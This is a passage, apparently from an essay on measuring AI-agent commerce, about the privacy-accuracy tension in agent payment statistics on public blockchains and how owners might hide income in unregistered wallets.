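Privacy conflicts more directly with accuracy. According to ForkLog, the systems that identify agents should be separate from those that move money, so that an agent can prove it is reliable without exposing its owner's confidential information. A compiler could fill in the ledger without knowing who the owners were, but could not check prices between affiliates. National statistical offices deal with this by keeping business registers confidential and publishing only totals. When payments are on a public blockchain, even totals can reveal too much. If the compiler publishes weekly sales of 70 and the blockchain shows that all customers but one paid 65 in total, anyone can work out that the last customer paid 5. The compiler would have to merge small categories or publish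 them late.

Strict reporting could also make leaks harder to find. The unreported purchase of 30 is visible because the money came from a registered wallet. If new rules made registered wallets burdensome, the agent's owner might take some of the income in an unregistered wallet and pay for the data from there. Errors and omissions would return to zero, and the accounts would look better even though they covered less of the trade. A gateway operator should therefore watch for a sudden fall in both recorded sales and purchases while agents use as much computing as before.
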